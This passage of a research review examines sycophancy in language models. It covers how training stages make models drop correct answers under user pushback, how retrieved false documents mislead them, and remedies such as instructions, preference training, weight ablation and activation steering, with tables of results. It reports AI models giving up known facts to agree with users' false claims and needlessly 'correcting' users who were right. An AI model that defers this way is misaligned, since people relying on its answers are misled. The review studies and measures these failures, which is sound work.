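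Results differed in conversation, where the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test kept most of their answers, and almost all of the ones they held most firmly. Every post-trained model gave up more answers than its base model did. The released models gave up over half of their most loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

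Naming a wrong answer was even more effective. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" in 12% to 52% of cases when it came before the question, and in 61% to 100% when it came in reply to their own answer. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to claims in a prompt during pretraining, and learn to give up a stated answer during post-training. The second conclusion is slightly too simple, because Llama 3.1's base model also adopted the user's answer about half the time in conversation, and a base model that repeats its earlier letter may just be continuing a pattern.

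### A second comparison

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three broader tests to track three models through training. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematics or medical question after rebuttals that escalate from a simple objection to arguments and citations. The opinion test measures how often a model agrees with a user's stated views, where 50% is neutral. The social test measures how often a model is excessively validating when it gives personal advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage.

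| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
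| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimisation raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned checkpoints already had at least 92% of the score they reached after preference optimisation. That percentage includes the base model's score, so it can understate the effect of preference optimisation. The 92% comes from Tülu 3's opinion test, in which fine-tuning added 12.7 points to the base model's score and preference optimisation added another 7.2, more than a third of the combined increase.

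Both comparisons found substantial deference in fine-tuned models that had not yet gone through preference optimisation. Tülu 3 is the only model whose post-training both examined, and each found that preference optimisation made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer. Base models kept their answers against a bare objection in one study but deferred most often in the other. The rebuttals in the pushback test included arguments, which may explain much of the difference. Base models also tend to write malformed replies, and Yang and colleagues had to filter many of these out.

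A third study complicates the case against preference optimisation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this stage more than doubled sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, whereas Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 2 to 4 points in the same model. The result evidently depends heavily on the test used. The third study also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teacher models. A student became more sycophantic when the teacher that supplied the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the one that supplied the rejected answers. Preference optimisation can therefore pass on deference even if no rater chose an answer for agreeing.

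Human preferences may also influence a model through fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had gone through preference training. A fine-tuned checkpoint could therefore have learned a tendency to agree that another model had acquired from human raters.

Attributing deference to "pretraining" needs care, because that stage can include text that resembles instructions and answers. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, mostly using moral judgements, with a smaller check on factual claims. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, deference jumped late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps of the point where the developers added such text. Before the jump, a user's contrary opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points more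 than a neutral remark did. Afterwards, the difference was 59 points. Another model, Apertus, changed little until fine-tuning. Deference may depend on when a model first sees many examples of an assistant responding to someone, whether that happens in pretraining or post-training.

### Models also follow false claims from other people

If deference were mainly an attempt to win the user's approval, a false claim should sway a model much less when it comes from someone else. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested this on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers took difficult exam questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a wrong option. To make the mistake plausible, they used the wrong option that another language model rated most likely.

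All four models sometimes followed the false claim when it came from a third party, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. They followed credible sources far more often than the user. They also adopted an unnamed source's answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and another source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the one from whichever looked more trustworthy. However, an unsupported claim was more effective when presented as the user's own view than as the view of a friend or stranger.

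The researchers then varied who would see the answer. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would read it and might respond. In the other, it said that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. The models could say who would receive the answer and could use that information in a separate points game, so they had not ignored the instructions.

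This is good evidence that the models were not agreeing strategically to win over a reader. It is weaker evidence against preference training as a cause, because a habit that training rewarded can persist when no reward is available. Both versions of the prompt also included a statement that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any effect of the audience.

Personal information about the user can make a model agree more, even when it has no bearing on the claim. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the query raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text on other topics slightly lowered it, so models evidently do not treat context only as evidence.

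### Resisting users and accepting corrections

A model that never changed its answer would resist false claims but also reject valid corrections. The in-context updating study therefore added questions that the models initially got wrong, and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the right answer in 21% of cases when the user suggested it and in 27% when a credible source did. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

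These figures average over helpful and harmful suggestions, so the 21% for Opus 5 is not the share of known facts it gave up. A low rate of agreement can be misleading. Opus 5 resisted the user much better than Sonnet 5 did, but it also passed up many corrections from sources that the prompt described as reliable.

The researchers also compared each model with itself, with and without simple measures against sycophancy, to rule out that Opus 5 was just holding its answers more firmly against any influence. Some of these measures were instructions that mentioned only the user, but they also reduced the influence of other sources. The reductions in the user's influence and in that of other sources correlated at 0.87 in the four commercial models and 0.90 in two open ones.

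### Removing 1,000 weights

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without sharing any machinery. The researchers looked for shared machinery in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model gave in to a user, then estimated what would happen to those replies if they set a single weight $w$ to zero:

$$\Delta \ell \approx -w \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the sycophantic reply, so a positive score means removing the weight should make the reply less likely. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, ranked the rest by this score, and set the top 1,000 to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

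Llama's deference rate on new questions fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size made almost no difference. Scores on general tests stayed close to the originals, and the models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

The intervention also weakened the models' response to reliable sources, although the researchers chose the weights without using any. The table shows how far, in log-odds, a claim moved each model towards the answer the claim asserted.

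| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's false claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User's correct claim | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source's false claim | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source's correct claim | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the effect of a user's false claim fell by 35%, but the effect of a reliable source's correction fell by 53%. Qwen did better, with reductions of 42% and 25% respectively. Both models became less open to corrections as they became more resistant to false claims, but the size of this tradeoff varied, so it may be possible to find methods that separate the two.

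The researchers also repeated the selection using examples of models following reliable sources, with no user claims. This recovered 39% of the original 1,000 weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy recovered 85% and 70%, so the two behaviors share many of these weights, but far from all.

The test covered only two small models and multiple-choice questions, which limits what it can establish. The method scores weights one at a time but removes them together, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination. The method also did not consistently reduce flattering feedback or excessive validation, which suggests that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours.

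Some of the 1,000 shared weights might also just help carry a mentioned option through to the answer, rather than help the model weigh evidence. Users and reliable sources both named an answer option, and Yao and colleagues found that naming an option had a large effect even without an endorsement. Repeating the test with an option mentioned but not endorsed would help settle this.

### What is left for memorisation?

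The three explanations are mostly compatible. Pretraining on ordinary text gives a model practice in using information in the prompt, fine-tuning shows it how an assistant responds to objections, and preference optimisation can strengthen or weaken the resulting tendency. Ordinary use of context describes what the model does with a claim, while pretraining and post-training concern when it learned to do so.

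They conflict if we assume that models use context by weighing evidence sensibly. A model that weighed evidence well would give up its least certain answers first. But when the user named an alternative in conversation, the post-trained OLMo-2 models gave up all of their firmest answers, and the post-trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral models gave up nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter. Fine-tuning or later training therefore seems to have taught most of these models something close to a rule that a user who objects is right.

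Memorisation can still affect the outcome by giving the true answer an initial lead. In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, this lead limits how much a gentle push can do. The lead also largely decided the outcome in the single-message tests by Yao and colleagues. In those tests, the push from a false claim varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead varied much more. But not all of the lead comes from learning facts. Post-training made it two to twenty times larger, usually with little change in accuracy.

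Huang and Cai supplied the model's first verdict on each factual claim, then compared the effect of a user's opinion with that of a neutral remark. How readily a model abandoned the verdict without pressure typically explained 45% of the variation between claims in how far the opinion moved it, leaving more than half unexplained. Some of that 45% could reflect how well the model had stored each fact.

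The rest depended heavily on post-training. Once a model's behaviour without pressure was accounted for, its base checkpoint was little help in predicting which questions it would later yield on. For Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint from its own preference stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model with the same pretraining but different post-training removed 19%. So two models that had memorised the same text could yield on different questions.

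## What helps a model say what it knows?

A chatbot might wrongly name Francis as the current pope for three reasons. Its training text may end before Leo XIV's election, so it lacks the fact. It may have stored the fact but fail to recall it. Or it may repeat the error of a user who insists that Francis is still pope. Web search can supply a missing fact, thinking can help with recall, and several prompts and training methods make models less likely to defer to users. Fixing one problem can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

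Search does not stop a model from accepting a user's mistake. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested chatbots with web search on news that was usually less than a day old. Models that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% correctly when the researchers added a false detail to the question. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

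Thinking can improve a model's recall and also make it defer more to users. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking raised Qwen-Plus's accuracy from 53.3% to 61.3% when the user gave no opinion, but also made the model more likely to swap a correct answer for a user's wrong one.

Reducing deference does not correct facts the model has wrong. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained models with a reward meant to favor the answer that the model's own knowledge best supports. They acknowledge that the reward would preserve any errors in that knowledge.

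### What search adds

In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a separate comparison, switching off search lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. The events happened after the models' training data ended, so the models must have inferred or guessed the answers they still got right without search. With five options, guessing alone would score 20%.

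In over 70% of the errors, the chatbot's search had found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When the chatbot found the right source, it nearly always gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, where the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Accuracy also fell by 16% to 17% on average when the chatbots had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

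Search helps weak models most, but it may not be enough for them to catch up. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which tested how well models detect false statements, found that weaker models with search results could still trail the best models without them.

### When the document is wrong

A model that relies on supplied text can also repeat errors in that text. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 systems documents in which they had edited one statement to support a wrong answer. They counted how often a system adopted that answer on trivia questions it had answered correctly without documents. One instruction told the systems to follow the documents even if the documents seemed mistaken, and another allowed them to use their own knowledge. The table averages the results over three positions of the false answer within the text.

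| Systems | Told to follow the documents | Allowed to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models accessed through online services | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained by reward to use search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Some of the errors in the first column occurred because the models followed their instructions. The errors in the second column are more worrying, because there the models were allowed to ignore the document. The models trained to search were the most easily misled, although they differ from the others in other ways too. When the documents were accurate, the instruction changed each group's average accuracy by half a point or less, so letting the models use their own knowledge did little harm in this test.

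The problem is worse when every retrieved document is wrong. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o lost about 57% of its correct answers in this case, and Llama 3.1 lost about 56%.

A program can also shift the model's word choices towards what the model remembers as it generates text. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that one such method raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 65.4 percentage points on a test with altered facts. But the method can recover only facts that the model can access without the document. A model that discounted all documents would also reject a correct news report about Leo XIV.

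### Telling a model not to defer

The easiest remedy for deference is to instruct the model not to go along with the user's opinion unless it is true. Liu and colleagues tested such an instruction on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search queries, using Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, which could answer yes, no or uncertain. Each cell in the table gives three percentages: with no user opinion, with a wrong opinion, and with the same wrong opinion plus the instruction.

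| Model | Thinking | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | off | 53.3 → 51.7 → 54.4 | 20.6 → 26.8 → 26.0 | 26.2 → 21.5 → 19.6 |
| Qwen | on | 61.3 → 56.1 → 63.3 | 29.3 → 41.4 → 33.5 | 9.5 → 2.5 → 3.2 |
| DeepSeek | off | 51.5 → 47.4 → 47.3 | 21.0 → 22.1 → 15.8 | 27.5 → 30.5 → 36.9 |
| DeepSeek | on | 56.7 → 54.8 → 51.6 | 19.9 → 26.9 → 22.8 | 23.3 → 18.3 → 25.6 |
| Doubao | off | 44.3 → 42.1 → 37.8 | 12.5 → 21.6 → 12.3 | 43.2 → 36.3 → 50.0 |
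| Doubao | on | 62.8 → 63.0 → 58.5 | 21.1 → 31.1 → 31.5 | 16.1 → 5.9 → 10.0 |

With the instruction, Qwen with thinking was slightly more accurate than it had been without any opinion. For Doubao without thinking, the instruction removed the extra wrong answers, but it also made correct answers rarer because the model answered "uncertain" half the time. The instruction would still look successful for Doubao on a test that counted only agreement with false claims.

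The totals also don't show how individual answers changed. A wrong opinion made DeepSeek switch to the wrong answer on 12.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking, and to "uncertain" on 18.4%. Someone checking a false health rumour would be told it was true in the first case and get no help in the second.

Thinking made all three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to switch from "uncertain" to agreeing with the user's mistake. Qwen made the latter switch 56.1% of the time, although few of its answers were uncertain to begin with. Direct switches from right to wrong became more common in Qwen and less common in the other two.

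When the user was right, the instruction lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 64.4% for Qwen with thinking and from 52.7% to 42.5% for Doubao without it. Some of the added uncertainty may come from another change to the prompt, which spelled out when to answer "uncertain".

Changing how the prompt presents the disagreement may work better than telling the model not to defer to the user. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that a third-person prompt reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a study in which rewriting the user's claim as a neutral question worked better than asking the model not to be sycophantic.

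### Training a model to hold firm

Mytsyk and colleagues compared five ways of training SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true-or-false questions. They then asked it 100 new questions with and without a user's opinion. Before this training, adding the opinion changed about 23% of its answers. For the last column of the table, they also asked the model to predict how many people would answer "true".

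| Training method | Answers changed by the opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present, change in points | Answers changed, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of correct answers despite an opinion | 1% | +22 | 2% |
| Training only the attention heads most responsible | 3% | +19 | 19% |
| Reward for surprisingly common answers | 4% | +13 | 7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | +17 | 2% |
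| Rewarded reasoning found by search (SMART) | 17% | 0 | 16% |

Training on examples did best and took few resources. But the test had only 100 questions, so the gap between 1% and 4% is three answers. Training selected heads worked only with the prompt used in training. It made the model less accurate with the other prompt.

The reward for surprisingly common answers is the only method in the table that needs no answer key. The model writes 64 replies to a question, each with an answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. An answer's score is

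$$I = \log \frac{\bar{x}}{\bar{y}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the share of replies that give this answer and $\bar{y}$ is the share they predicted, averaged geometrically. If 60% of the replies say "false" but they predicted 40%, each of those replies earns log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all the replies agree with the user and predict that they will, they earn nothing. A second term rewards accurate predictions.

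The theory behind this reward does not fully explain why it worked, because rewarding only the predictions, whatever answer came with them, reduced deference nearly as much. On the same true-or-false test, the full reward had no clear effect on three of the four other models that Mytsyk and colleagues tried. Training with it also took roughly 80 times as much computation as training on examples.

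None of these results shows whether the trained model would still accept a valid correction. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both how often a model held firm when it was right and how often it accepted a correction when it was wrong. A user challenged its correct answers by suggesting a wrong one without evidence. If its first answer was wrong, the researchers gave it a note supporting the right one. They used preference optimisation to train Llama 3.1 8B either only to hold firm or to do that and also accept the notes. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

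| Questions | Hold firm: giving in | Hold firm: accepting notes | Both: giving in | Both: accepting notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On simple facts, the model became better at both resisting pressure and accepting evidence, so a model can learn to resist pressure without becoming less open to evidence. The damage was worst on fact-checking, but adding examples of accepted notes prevented it. Results also depend on the starting model. Qwen3-8B gave in least before training, but after it was trained to resist pressure, it gave in more often on all four sets.

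### Changing the hidden states

Steering a model's hidden states needs no further training. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, took a direction from the difference between honest and dishonest prompts and added it across the layers. The strength at layer $\ell$ follows a bell curve around the middle layer $\mu$:

$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

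With $\mu = 16$ and $\sigma = 4$, layer 16 gets the full strength, layer 12 gets 61% and layer 8 gets 14%.

On MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its own neutral answers, bell-curve steering raised the honesty score of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 38.0. It also raised the score of Qwen2.5 7B from 27.0 to 33.9, while steering a single layer lowered it to 24.4. In Mistral-7B, however, steering a single layer did better, scoring 40.7 compared with 32.9 for the bell curve. The gains may be slightly inflated, because Góral and colleagues chose the settings on a quarter of MASK and included that quarter in the average they report. Even with steering, these models' scores stayed low.

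Ma and colleagues also tried steering. Their best setting for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA reduced giving in by 9.4 points, while training the model to hold firm reduced it by 26.6. The steering also raised acceptance of notes by 4.5 points.

Training can also use internal directions. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised models during preference training when their preference between two answers depended on a direction linked to sycophancy. The penalty reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion weights and preserved their general abilities.

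### Correcting users who are right

Some methods check what a question assumes, for example that France has a king, before answering it. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that the more false assumptions a method caught, the worse it generally did on ordinary questions, because it also "corrected" users who had made no mistake.

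Fact-checking was the weak point. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93.7% of the false assumptions in a set of questions built from the database Wikidata, but also 23.7% of the true ones. On cancer questions, it rejected 69% of the true assumptions, and 79% when it also used thinking.

Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in only about 13 of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations. If each question had one assumption and Gemini made errors at the same rates as on the Wikidata questions, it would correct about 12 of the 13 mistaken users but also 21 of the 87 who were right, so nearly two-thirds of its corrections would be wrong.

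When Wang and colleagues weighted their scores by this 13% rate, simply answering the question was the best method overall. But their scoring treats a missed mistake and a needless correction as about equally bad. In medicine, a missed mistake can do far more harm, and false assumptions may also be more common.

A model that notices a false assumption may also still fail to find the right answer. In the news study, the chatbot that noticed the most false details (80%) came second in accuracy on those questions, behind one that noticed only 59%.

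### What a sound test includes

A sound test first checks whether the model knows each fact, using several attempts and wordings. Zhou and colleagues and Ma and colleagues counted a fact as known after a single correct answer, so their results include some lucky guesses. Researchers should also use the same set of facts when comparing a model before and after a remedy. Otherwise, a remedy that made the model forget the facts it held least firmly would seem to make it more resistant.

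A test also needs true corrections alongside the false claims. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants with both correct and incorrect suggestions, on 600 multiple-choice items with three wordings of each prompt. It found that how readily a model changes its answer does not by itself show whether it does so selectively. For example, a model that accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 80% of incorrect ones changes its answer more readily, but much less selectively, than one that accepts 60% and 10%.

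The true and false claims should also have the same form and wording. The notes in the study by Ma and colleagues always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would have scored perfectly on them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy.

Neutral controls show how many answers would have changed without the user's claim. If a model switches to a particular wrong answer 30% of the time after a false claim and 8% of the time after an irrelevant remark of similar length, the claim accounts for the 22-point difference. Deference cannot explain all of DeepSeek's changes, because with thinking off, its accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48.1% even when the user's opinion was right.
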